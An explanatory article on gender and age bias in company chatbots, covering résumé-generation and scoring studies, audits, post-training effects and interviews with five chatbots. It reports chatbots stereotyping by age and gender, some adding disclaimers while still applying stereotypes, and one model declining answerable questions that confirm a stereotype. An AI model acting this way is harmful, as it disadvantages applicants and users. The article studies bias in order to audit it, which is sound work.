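# Gender and age bias in company chatbots

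## What is a company chatbot, and when is it biased by gender or age?

A company chatbot is a program that talks or writes in ordinary language on an organisation's behalf. Companies use chatbots to sort job applications, answer questions from staff, draft letters and reports, deal with customers and write advertising. Current chatbots run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

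A company chatbot is biased by gender or age if, without good reason, it makes worse decisions about women or men, or younger or older people, gives them worse service, or portrays them in a more demeaning way. Some answers should differ. For example, a 35-year-old and a 64-year-old asking about a state pension need different answers. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on how to test language models, allows for such cases by counting performance as fair when it is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups".

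### How the parts fit together

Suppose a hotel chain wants a chatbot that answers job applicants' questions and sorts their applications. It will probably pay a vendor for the use of a language model rather than build one. The hotel chain is then the deploying company, meaning the company that puts the chatbot to use.

The model generates text by calculating how likely each possible next word fragment is, given the text so far, then adding one fragment and repeating the calculation. Instructions, documents and the user's question all reach the model as one long text, and a change anywhere in that text can shift the probabilities. A first name at the top of a résumé can therefore affect the model's assessment of the candidate's bookkeeping skills. A cue is anything from which a model can infer gender or age, such as a name, a pronoun, a graduation year, a voice or a way of writing.

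A cue's effect depends first on how the model was trained. If the training text mostly calls nurses "she" and describes start-up founders as young, the model learns those associations before any company uses it. The vendor then uses post-training to shape how the model answers and what it avoids saying. People or other models grade sample answers, and the vendor adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. The graders' ideas about women, men and age can influence the model at this stage, and so can rules against insults based on gender or age.

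The hotel chain adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes. If the chain uses it to ask for "energetic recent graduates", age becomes a factor before the first application arrives. The chain may also connect the chatbot to company documents. A search program then picks out passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the text the model receives. Those passages could come from a handbook that refers to every manager as "he", or from a customer record with a title and a date of birth.

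Most companies also give the chatbot a persona, meaning a name, voice, picture and manner, which can contain cues about the chatbot's own gender or age. In *Ageism in AI*, the sociologist Stypińska (2021) noted a complaint that companies usually present their chatbots as young women. Some chatbots also have a memory, which carries notes from earlier chats into new ones. If an employee mentions retirement plans in March, the remark may still be part of the text the chatbot receives when she asks about a training course in June. The user's own message may also contain cues that nobody at the company put there.

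An older classification of bias in computer systems, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, fits this arrangement well. *AI ageism* (Stypinska, 2022) summarises it as bias that comes from existing social institutions, from technical choices, or from the setting in which people use a system. Old job advertisements in the training text would be an example of bias from existing institutions. A memory feature that brings a remark about retirement into the answer to an unrelated question is a technical choice. A chatbot that a retailer tested on young shoppers and then opened to pensioners may go wrong only because its setting changed. A vendor can test for some of these biases before a sale, but it cannot test a system prompt that its customer hasn't written yet.

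### How widely companies use them

Statistics Canada surveyed businesses in April and May 2026 and received 9,251 responses. Its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) estimates that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, and that 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. Multiplying the two shares shows that about one in twenty Canadian businesses had used virtual agents or chatbots in this way. The same calculation gives about one in seven for businesses with 100 or more employees.

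These estimates are probably low for the uses that matter here. The question was about goods and services, so a business that used a chatbot only to sort applications or draft memos could reasonably have answered no. Such office work is common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US Census Bureau survey that began in November 2025. Of the firms using AI, 52% applied it to sales and marketing, more than to any other function. Writing or editing was the most common worker task for generative AI, at 85%.

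Workers also use chatbots that their employers never chose. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in mid-2026 that 55% of people in work used AI for their job or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. The two surveys measure different things, but the ONS says one likely reason for the gap is that employees use AI independently. A manager who pastes three résumés into a public chatbot and asks which is best is using it as a screening tool, with no system prompt from the company and perhaps without the company's knowledge.

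### Three kinds of harm

Researchers classify the harm by what a person loses. Allocative harm means getting an unequal share of jobs, pay or other goods. The hotel chain's chatbot causes allocative harm if it ranks older applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones and fewer older applicants get interviews as a result.

Representational harm is the demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. A marketing chatbot causes this harm if it writes an advertisement in which a patient young man explains a booking app to a baffled grandmother. The advertisement repeats a familiar stereotype about older women to everyone who sees it, even though nobody has lost a job or a room. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) traces the distinction between allocative and representational harm to a framework that Kate Crawford presented in 2017.

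Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group of users than for another. For example, a telephone chatbot might misunderstand older callers more often, so that they must repeat themselves or give up. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts that extra effort as a harm even when the caller eventually gets the right answer.

The same text can cause both representational and allocative harm. Suppose a chatbot drafts references for two equally good employees and calls the man brilliant and the woman pleasant. The stereotyped description is a representational harm, and if the next employer relies on it, the woman may also lose a job, which is an allocative harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* says that representational harm often contributes to allocative harm in this way but is also damaging in itself. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) describes representational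 harm as slower to develop, longer lasting and less obvious than allocative harm, which is quick and tied to a particular application.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish what a system does with its words, such as stereotyping a group, from the effect of those words in the world, and they reserve the word "harm" for the effect. On that view, representational harm is awkward to measure because counting stereotyped sentences in a chatbot's output measures only the system's behaviour. Finding out whether those sentences led readers to think less of older women, for example, requires a study of readers.

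### Different treatment and unequal results

A chatbot can disadvantage a group in two ways. It may treat people differently because of a cue, as when it scores the same application lower under the name Margaret than under the name Michael. It may also apply one neutral rule to everyone and still produce unequal results. Suppose a hotel chain tells its chatbot to reject anyone with a career break longer than a year, and 10% of the men and 25% of the women who apply have had one. If the chatbot applies the rule consistently, 90% of the men pass but only 75% of the women do. US lawyers call the first pattern disparate treatment and the second disparate impact, and each carries different legal duties.

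In Stypińska's example of age bias, a company has tended to hire people who finished school after a certain date, and software that learns from its hiring record may come to favour younger candidates, although nobody has mentioned age. Whether a neutral rule like this is unfair depends largely on whether the job requires it. A hotel would find it easier to defend a preference for recent food-safety training than one for recent degrees.

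The two patterns are harder to tell apart in a language model, because there is often no written rule to inspect. A model might give a low score to an applicant who graduated in 1989 because it associates that date with old age, or because it associates recent study with current skills, and the applicant sees the same rejection either way.

The usual tool for separating them is the paired audit. A researcher gives the system two inputs that differ only in a cue, for instance one résumé under a woman's name and under a man's, and compares the answers. Since everything else is the same, a difference that persists over many such pairs must come from the cue. (How many pairs are enough is a matter of statistics.)

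The method works well for names but less well for age, because a realistic older applicant usually also has more experience, so the two résumés differ in more than age. It can also miss neutral rules. If both versions of the résumé contain the same two-year career break, the hotel chain's chatbot will reject both, and the audit will show no difference between women and men. Someone has to compare the results for real applicants by group to discover that the rule excludes more women.

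### Reproducing an inequality or enlarging it

Inequalities at work existed before chatbots, so an unequal result does not by itself show how much the chatbot contributed. A chatbot reproduces an inequality if it repeats it at its existing size, and amplifies the inequality if it makes it larger. To apply either term, researchers need a benchmark, which is a stated level of inequality to compare with, and their conclusion can change with the benchmark they choose.

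Suppose the hotel chain is hiring chefs. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 are women, and the chatbot shortlists 100 people, 24 of them women. Women make up 20% of the chain's current chefs, so the chatbot has narrowed the imbalance compared with the existing workforce. But suppose that a year earlier, the chain's human recruiters also shortlisted 100 people from an identical pool, 27 of them women. The recruiters advanced 9.0% of the women and 10.4% of the men, while the chatbot advanced 8.0% of the women and 10.9% of the men. Compared with the recruiters, the chatbot has amplified the inequality, doubling the gap between the sexes from about 1.4 to about 2.9 percentage points.

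The two comparisons suit different questions. Workforce statistics suit a question about portrayal, such as whether a chatbot asked to describe a hundred chefs makes more of them men than would be true of a hundred real chefs. For a hiring decision, the better benchmark is usually what people decided about the same applicants, because it shows what changed when the company brought in the chatbot. Records of those decisions are harder to get than national statistics, so it is tempting to use the statistics instead.

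Matching a benchmark also does not make a chatbot fair. If the recruiters were prejudiced, a chatbot that matched them exactly would not amplify their prejudice, but it would still apply it to every later applicant. Equal treatment is a separate standard, which a chatbot can fail to meet even if it does better than the people it replaced.

### Gendered ageism

Stypinska quotes Robert Butler's classic definition of ageism as "a process of systematic stereotyping and discrimination against people because they are old". Later definitions also include favourable stereotypes. Young people can be disadvantaged by their age too, for instance when a chatbot treats a 23-year-old as unreliable.

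There is no agreed age at which "older" begins. According to Stypińska, ageism at work generally starts at about 45, but in one survey of technology workers, a quarter of those in their early thirties saw their age as an obstacle to getting a new job. Two audits that report on "older workers" may therefore cover quite different age groups.

Gendered ageism is disadvantage that arises from gender and age together, as with older women at work. A check that looks at gender and age separately can miss it. The table uses invented results for 650 applicants for front-desk manager jobs to show how many people in each group a chatbot advances to interview.

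| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60 of 100 (60%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Older | 15 of 50 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| All | 75 of 150 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 325 of 650 (50%) |

Older women advance at a rate of 30%, half that of older men or younger women. A company that compared only women with men, and older with younger applicants, would miss this, because all four of those groups advance at 50%. Younger women's higher rate offsets the low rate of older women in the total for women, and older men's does the same in the total for older applicants. For the totals to balance, younger men must also fall slightly short of 50%, but their shortfall is ten people out of 400, while that of older women is ten out of 50.

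Real figures will rarely cancel out so exactly, but the compounding has been observed. Stypińska describes a study in which software that estimated age from photographs did poorly on people over 60, and worse on older women of colour. A paired audit can detect the same pattern in a chatbot if the researcher prepares four versions of each résumé (a younger woman, a younger man, an older woman and an older man) and reports all four results.

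## How do stereotypes on the web become a chatbot's assumptions?

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, so stereotypes common there can reappear in a company chatbot's drafts. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) traces one stereotype, that working women are young, from online pictures and text to résumés written by ChatGPT.

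### Women look younger online than at work

The researchers collected nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. About 657,000 of the images came from Google searches in August 2020 for social categories such as "doctor" or "neighbour". The researchers paid 6,392 people to judge the gender and age of the faces. Three people judged each face, choosing from seven age bands that ran from 0–11 to 75 and over. On average, they placed women below men by about a third of a band in ordinary Google searches and about 0.7 of a band on Wikipedia.

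Judges can misread a person's age, but the researchers could calculate celebrities' real ages from their dates of birth and the dates of the photographs. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google's and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Since these ages are real, the gap reflects a skewed selection of people. In Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025), Guilbeault attributes the skew partly to hiring in the entertainment industry and says image search tends to amplify whatever most people click on.

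In US workforce data, by contrast, occupations with more women did not have a significantly lower median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. Figures that combine gender and age exist for only five broad industries. In three of them (sales, services, and production and transportation), women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but Google's images for the same industries showed men as older.

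The census data don't separate occupations within an industry, so they cannot show whether female and male doctors are the same age. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that the census found no age difference among doctors and bankers. The distortion does tend to be worse in high-status jobs, but status and pay account for only about 1% of the variation in Google's age gap across occupations.

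### Reading associations from a language model

Women may look younger in online photographs because of make-up and filters. Delecourt explains in Walsh's account for UC Berkeley that this is one reason the researchers turned to text.

A language model represents each word or phrase as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. If the training text mostly pairs "nurse" with "she", the embedding of "nurse" moves closer to those of words for women. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

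Guilbeault and colleagues took their main result from GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model whose embeddings anyone can inspect. They wrote 50 sentences about men or boys, such as "he is a boy", and 50 matching sentences about women or girls. They did the same for young and old people. They then calculated two scores for each of 3,495 social categories:

gender score = average similarity to the male sentences − average similarity to the female sentences

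age score = average similarity to the old sentences − average similarity to the young sentences

Suppose "secretary" has a similarity of 0.30 to the male sentences and 0.36 to the female ones. Its gender score is −0.06, so it leans female.

The correlation between the gender and age scores was 0.87, so categories that lean male nearly always lean old as well. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the categories lie on a single rising line, and 0 would mean that the scores have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.87 gives 0.76, so a straight line accounts for about 76% of the variation in the age scores. Interns and secretaries were near the young, female end, and directors of research were near the old, male end. The correlation does not measure the age gap in years or the share of older workers in the training text who were men.

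Part of the correlation may reflect rank or the form of words. "Senior" can mean old or high-ranking, an intern is young almost by definition, and "chairman of the board", which is also at the old, male end, contains the word "man". But the researchers found similar results when they changed the sentences, controlled for the gender and age connotations of words, or tested eight other models, including GPT-4. The link is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, though its exact strength depends on how researchers build the two scales.

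Embeddings also do not determine what a chatbot will write, so a more direct test is to have the model complete a sentence. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), small models choose a name for the gap in sentences like "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday".

The gender a chatbot assumes also depends on the task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares the genders that models associate with 22 roles, such as occupations, with survey results from four countries. The models' answers were close to the survey results when they were asked directly which gender they associated with a role. When they wrote stories or scripts about someone in the same role, they made the character male more often than those answers would suggest. A company that checks its chatbot only by asking it about stereotypes could miss stereotypes in the drafts the chatbot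 writes.

### What an image search does to people's estimates

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether online pictures influence people. In November 2023, 459 US adults each completed an online task covering 22 occupations. One group searched Google Images for each occupation, uploaded a picture of a worker, labelled the worker's gender and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars, then estimated the average age of people in each job and said which gender they associated with it.

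For the same occupation, people who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) says image searches amplify the perceived age gap by this amount. That estimate is too high because the participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women may have been more likely to upload a picture of one.

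The control group, which did not look at pictures of workers, provides a better baseline. Its members already estimated that people in jobs they associated with women were 2.15 years younger than people in jobs they associated with men. Searching for pictures of workers widened that gap by 0.84 years.

The control group also named the ideal age for a new recruit in each occupation. The more strongly they associated an occupation with men, the older their ideal recruit tended to be, with a correlation of 0.58. People with these beliefs write some of the text that later models learn from.

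### Résumés for invented applicants

The study's test of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, is the part closest to office use. The article dates the test to June 2024, although its reporting summary gives July and August. The researchers gave the model a name and an occupation and asked for a résumé with a date of birth, a graduation date, total years of relevant experience and a list of skills, all of which the model had to invent.

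The test produced 34,560 résumés for named applicants, half of them for women, by combining 32 names with 54 occupations and repeating each combination 20 times. Some names suggest an older or younger person, so the researchers used female and male names that matched in perceived age, popularity, familiarity and ethnicity.

On average, the model made women 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, with graduation dates 1.3 years later and 0.92 fewer years of experience. It also made women younger and men older than unnamed applicants, shifting both groups in the stereotypical direction. When the researchers let the model choose the applicant's gender, the men were again older, by 1.3 years, so the result does not depend on the 32 names.

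Because a model writes one fragment at a time, a weak association can affect a whole résumé. A female name may make later birth years slightly more probable, and the birth year then affects which graduation dates and career lengths are likely. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault describes "countless opportunities for stereotypes to slip in". His example is a construction job, where the model may emphasise the ability to fix things, a skill people stereotypically associate with men.

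No one could detect an average difference of 1.6 years from a single résumé, and few employers need résumés for invented people. The test is more relevant to everyday tasks in which a chatbot fills in missing details, such as inventing a typical employee for a training manual or turning an applicant's sparse notes into a full CV. An applicant would probably correct a wrong date of birth, but she might keep a description that makes her work sound more junior than it was.

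Names can affect a model's wording even when age stays the same. Leininger, Veit and colleagues combined 30 anonymised profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names each (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026). GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 turned these into résumés, with every applicant aged 40. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple statistical classifier could still reliably distinguish the résumés written for women from those written for men. It relied on small differences in how often the models used formally neutral words with much the same meaning, and removing names before screening would leave those differences in place.

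### How the model scored the résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues next gave each résumé back to GPT-4o mini and asked it for a score from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants scored higher, by an average of 0.04 points per additional year of age when occupation and name were held constant.

Age also raised men's scores more than women's. The researchers measured this difference with an interaction term in a statistical model. The term was also 0.04, meaning that each additional year raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years, that adds up to 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

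Older men received the highest scores, but young women outscored young men, and older women outscored younger women. The table uses invented scores that fit these findings.

| | Age 25 | Age 55 | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 95.5 | 96.1 | 0.6 |
| Man | 95.0 | 96.8 | 1.8 |
| Man's lead | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The 1.2 points are the change in the man's lead from age 25 to age 55. At 55 he leads by less than 1.2 points, because the woman was ahead at 25.

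News reports often obscured this detail. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* says that the chatbot ranked female applicants as less qualified than male ones, and only later mentions young men's lower scores. Stanford University warns that such tools may put older women at a disadvantage. In this test, older women were at a disadvantage compared with older men but not with younger women.

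Whether 1.2 points would matter depends on how an employer uses the scores. The scores were bunched near the top of the scale, and the researchers' chart of estimated scores by age and gender runs only from 94 to 98. The difference would probably have no effect if an employer interviewed everyone scoring above 80, but it might if the employer took only the top ten of 500, because small differences could then decide who gets an interview. The researchers scored the résumés one at a time and did not simulate a shortlist, so their results do not show how many interviews women would lose.

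### A model marking its own work

The result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o mini scored résumés that it had written itself. Older applicants usually have more experience, and the researchers did not control for experience or skills. The higher scores for older applicants could reflect their experience, which an employer might well want.

The extra benefit for older men has at least two possible explanations. The model may have scored similar résumés differently because of the name, or it may have written stronger résumés for older men and then scored the text consistently. Both would be biases, but bias in scoring would affect applicants who wrote their own résumés, whereas bias in writing would affect people who used the chatbot to draft them. A paired audit that swapped the female and male names on the finished résumés would help distinguish between the two.

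Audits that hold the résumé fixed have produced different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of thirteen models favoured women and only one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured men. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) changed applicants' graduation dates but not their jobs or skills, and all ten of the chat-ready models they tested favoured the younger version. Neither audit repeats the 2024 test, but both give reason to doubt that its scores predict how a chatbot will rank real applicants.

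*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality. Such a preference would not by itself explain a difference between women and men here, since one model wrote every résumé. But it could make the scores a poor guide to how the model would treat applications written by people.

### Did the web cause it?

The study found the same stereotype in pictures, embeddings and résumés, which makes a common origin plausible, but it did not trace the stereotype from particular web pages into GPT-4o mini. That would require training two models that differ only in whether their training text contains the stereotype, then comparing the résumés they write. OpenAI does not publish the training data. Guilbeault thinks the causal explanation is probably complex, according to Stanford University. One expert consulted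 by Science Media Centre Spain praised the study's large-scale method but named the unknown causal mechanism as its main limitation, and also noted that the census data and the participants were all from the United States.

Post-training could also have strengthened, weakened or reversed what the model learned from web text. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after this stage. Afterwards, the selection rate for older applicants had fallen by about 3.6 percentage points relative to the rate for younger ones, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Some of a chatbot's assumptions about age may therefore come from the vendor's post-training, and filtering web text would not remove those.

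### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full résumé test on a model in use in late 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns the ages that models choose when nobody specifies one. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, collected 594 short stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 on everyday subjects such as employment, online banking and making friends. When the prompt asked for a story about "a person", the main characters' median age was 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. In stories about employment or career growth, the median was 26. Another model estimated most of the ages from clues in the text, but the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age.

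*The Personality Trap* (2026) found similar behavior in somewhat older models, which invented people based on personality test results. The invented people were 28 to 32 years old on average. A marketing team that asks a chatbot to describe a typical customer may therefore get someone around 30, whatever the age of its actual customers.

A model that assumes people are young does not necessarily favour younger workers in hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and on the reverse claim. Nine favoured older workers, most of them weakly. The test did not separate older women from older men, and *BiasLab* recommends doing so because of the 2024 résumé results.

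## Do chatbots guard against ageism as they guard against sexism?

Several widely used chatbots hesitate to guess a person's gender but readily guess their age. Vendors teach this caution in post-training and can teach it for gender without teaching it for age.

### How post-training can miss a stereotype

Suppose graders compare two answers to the question "Who probably runs this Instagram account?" One is "a young woman" and the other is "it could be anyone". If they prefer the cautious answer here and in many other examples about gender, the model learns to give cautious answers to questions about women and men.

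Chatbots' caution about gender may not extend to age. If few of the training examples concern age, or if graders regard "probably in their twenties" as a helpful guess, the model's existing associations remain. Post-training can even increase age bias, as it did in the résumé tests by Bone and colleagues, where older applicants fared worse afterward.

Developers are also more likely to correct a bias that they measure. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* tests whether the chatbot answers people differently because of their names. The study covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, but not age. It may have omitted age partly because a first name usually indicates gender more clearly. The bias chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the system card (a developer's safety report) for a 2026 model, lists a single evaluation, which also concerns fairness towards users.

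Amundsen's (2025) review of research on ageism and AI also points to datasets with too few older people and a lack of design standards that take age into account. Legal pressure may be weak too. Blackham (2026) estimates in *Over 45 and looking for a job?* that older workers in Australia pursue fewer than 0.09% of potential age discrimination complaints.

### Interviews with five chatbots

The most direct comparison of how chatbots guard against ageism and sexism is *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* (Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Big Data & Society*. The researchers interviewed ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Jasper and Perplexity much as sociologists interview people, holding one long conversation in English with each chatbot in early September 2024.

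A chatbot might adapt its answers to what it knows about a user, so the researchers tried to give it as little information as possible. They opened two email accounts under invented names and birthdates. They used browsers they did not normally use, after clearing the cookies and search histories, and routed their connection through the United Kingdom. They told the chatbots about the research but did not mention stereotypes or bias.

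One task was to guess the gender and age of three invented people from their digital habits. One person edited photos on Instagram and watched TikTok videos, while another liked long phone calls and followed public debates on Facebook and Twitter. The chatbots mostly placed the TikTok user in their teens or twenties and the Facebook user over 55. They were more careful about gender. Jasper and Copilot answered that both people "could be any gender". Perplexity declined to assign a gender because the descriptions did not indicate one, but it gave ages even though the descriptions did not mention age either.

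Belotti and colleagues call this a double standard of political correctness, but the chatbots' caution about gender was often superficial. After its disclaimer, Copilot described the TikTok user as female and the Facebook user as male. Gemini gave the same answers when it returned to the question of gender, and added that they were stereotypes. These chatbots may have learned to add a warning while still making the same gender associations.

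The researchers also asked which chatbot functions would be useful to different groups, and found what they call a double standard of utility. ChatGPT suggested simplified explanations, advice on medication and help with email for older people, and study support, content creation and games for younger people. Copilot associated young people with being "tech-savvy" and older people with "ease of use". Jasper and Gemini did better. Jasper suggested research and content creation for both age groups, and Gemini included learning new things among its uses for older people.

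Belotti and colleagues stress that the chatbots offered "tips" to the young and "assistance" to the old. But ChatGPT also offered older people "wellness tips" and younger people "assistance with research". The subjects offered to each age group differed more clearly than the wording did.

On this task the chatbots also stereotyped women and men. ChatGPT suggested advice on parenting and family life for women and advice on investing for men. Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity mentioned health and wellness only for women. A press release from the university UOC, *AI avoids sexism, but still discriminates based on age*, therefore overstates how well the chatbots avoid sexism. Although they were careful about assigning a gender to a person, they were much less careful about assuming what women and men are interested in. The researchers acknowledge that the questions encouraged such stereotypes by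 asking for generalisations about each group.

Five conversations are too few to show how often a chatbot behaves in these ways. Part of the contrast in the guessing task could also have a cause other than bias. If TikTok's heaviest users are mostly young but include similar numbers of women and men, anyone would be surer of a TikTok user's age than of their gender. A fairer test would use habits that are equally good clues to both.

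Fernández-Ardèvol told UOC that people who design and train chatbots have absorbed the idea that sexism is wrong but not that ageism is. That is plausible, but the study examined only the chatbots' answers, and the training text could produce similar answers.

### Asking ChatGPT which age group to employ

Blackham, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, told ChatGPT that she was an employer in the technology industry who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked what age group she should employ. ChatGPT recommended people aged 21 to 30 and also suggested those aged 30 to 45. It then drafted a job advertisement with phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective", which Blackham thinks would discourage older applicants. Her article, published in May 2026, does not give the model version or the dates of the tests.

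When she asked again some months later, the answer was "30s–50s". That range excludes people in their twenties and people over 60, so it hardly favours the young. The National's *Concern grows over AI ageism in recruitment* (2026) reports only the earlier range.

The two answers show that ChatGPT will sometimes name an age range when an employer asks for one, but they are too few to show how often. If it did so in only 22% of such conversations, the chance of seeing it in both of two attempts would still be about 5% (0.22 × 0.22), so a researcher using the usual 5% threshold could barely rule out a rate that low. The answers could have changed because of a new model, something in the account's history or chance. With 100 separate conversations, a researcher could estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points.

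The wording of the question also matters, because it implies that age is a sensible basis for hiring. To learn whether ChatGPT is more careful about gender, a researcher would also have to ask it whether to employ women or men for the same job, the same number of times. Blackham does not report that comparison.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT was more ageist than the people who might use it. Blackham cites a 2025 survey by the Australian HR Institute in which 18% of HR professionals were not open to hiring anyone aged 65 or over. Determining whether the chatbot reproduced or amplified recruiters' preferences would require asking recruiters her question about the technology job.

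### Questions that should have no answer

A larger set of questions gives a better idea of which stereotypes a model has learned. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used the age questions from BBQ, a widely used collection of test questions about social bias. Half of these age questions are ambiguous. For example, a 28-year-old and a 62-year-old meet for drinks after work, and the model must answer which of them works in tech. The text doesn't include their jobs, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

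The researchers asked GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, each question ten times and selected one answer to each for close reading. Of the 824 answers to ambiguous questions, 411 contained a stereotype or assumption about age. Nearly all of these fell into four groups.

| Subject | Answers | What the model wrote in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 175 | A pensioner feels overwhelmed by rapid change |
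| Mental and physical decline | 104 | An older man struggles to find the right words |
| Resistance to change | 73 | An 84-year-old may resist political change |
| Work | 56 | A 29-year-old is a software engineer and a 64-year-old is a retired lawyer |

The model often invented details that supported its choice. In the technology group, 105 answers portrayed the older person negatively and none portrayed the younger person that way. The answers about work, by contrast, often made the older person a manager or a senior professional, and none was negative. That may help explain why most models lean towards older workers in *BiasLab*, since a model can associate older people with both seniority and poor technology skills.

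In 22 cases GPT-3.5 declined to pick either person but still brought up a stereotype, for example that older adults find it harder to keep up with change. A test that counts only the final choice would record these answers as unbiased.

When Dewan and colleagues repeated the ambiguous questions with GPT-4, the share of answers that picked someone fell from 49% to 17%. Both figures include any picks that went against the stereotype.

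Newer models do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, tested without a system prompt, correctly answered "unknown" to 100% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ. Anthropic combines age with gender, race and other characteristics in one score, but a perfect average rules out a serious failure on age.

The combined score is less informative for questions that do supply the answer. Accuracy on these was 89.9%, so the model could be worse on age than on gender, or the reverse. It was also slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype. If a text states that a 78-year-old forgot a meeting, for example, declining to say who was forgetful is cautious but wrong.

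### Kindly stereotypes in longer texts

A model can pass a multiple-choice test and still write condescendingly about older people. Researchers use the term "benevolent ageism" for treating older people warmly while assuming that they are less capable and need help. Sojib and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism. Post-training could produce that pattern, because graders who look for insults have an obvious reason to reject a cruel joke about pensioners, but not a pleasant story about a grandson who fixes his grandmother's phone.

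Sojib and colleagues collected stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1. When the prompt asked for an older adult, a younger character helped the main character in about 55% of the stories, and someone of a similar age helped in only 8%. The older characters still solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger adults, a difference that was not statistically significant.

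Some of the praise also rested on low expectations. Llama described a woman eager for a career change "despite her age". A woman in a GPT-5 story about career growth learned to present confidently "without apologizing for her age". Both sentences are complimentary, and a filter for negative language would probably accept them, but in a company's training manual they would still imply that ambition is surprising in an older woman.

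*A comparative study of age-related stereotypes* (Hong and Choi, 2026) found a related pattern in two chatbot models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model both described older adults as having fewer ambitions and goals. Customers may encounter similar assumptions in marketing, and *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) tests for them in messages that models write for different age groups.

### When an answer should depend on age

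Developers sometimes have good reason to treat users of different ages differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18.

Older and younger people may also use chatbots for different things. The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) reports research by AARP, a US organisation for older people, which found that use of generative AI among people aged 50 and over rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. The article attributes the growth to everyday matters such as Medicare enrolment rather than office work. ChatGPT may therefore have described a real demand when it listed health information as useful to older people. But the same figures show how quickly a belief about older people and technology can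 go out of date. They are also a poor guide to what older employees want when they ask their employer's chatbot for help with a task such as a spreadsheet.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a paper on models that process speech, defines age bias as attributing a trait, ability or preference to someone "solely because of their perceived age". It accepts that stereotypes are not necessarily false, but objects that a system relying on them responds to a demographic group rather than to what the user needs.

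Even a true generalisation can make a service worse. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 older employees and 20 of its 100 younger ones want step-by-step instructions from its IT chatbot, and the rest want short answers. If the chatbot gives everyone short answers, 60 people get the wrong kind of answer. If it gives instructions to all the older employees and short answers to all the younger ones, 80 people get the wrong kind, 60 of them older and 20 younger. The chatbot would do better to ask employees which kind they want.

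A difference in skill can result from unfair treatment. Blackham told The National that employers often exclude older workers from training, which appears to confirm the belief that they are bad with technology. A chatbot that gave those workers only basic help would make it harder for them to catch up.

A company can tell a useful adjustment from a stereotype by running a paired audit that varies need as well as age. It could send its chatbot the same spreadsheet question from a 27-year-old beginner, a 27-year-old daily user, a 61-year-old beginner and a 61-year-old daily user. Beginners should get more explanation than daily users at either age. If the 61-year-old daily user gets the beginner's answer and the 27-year-old daily user does not, the chatbot is relying on a stereotype. The company should also check whether the simpler answer omits anything important and whether the user can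 easily ask for the full version.

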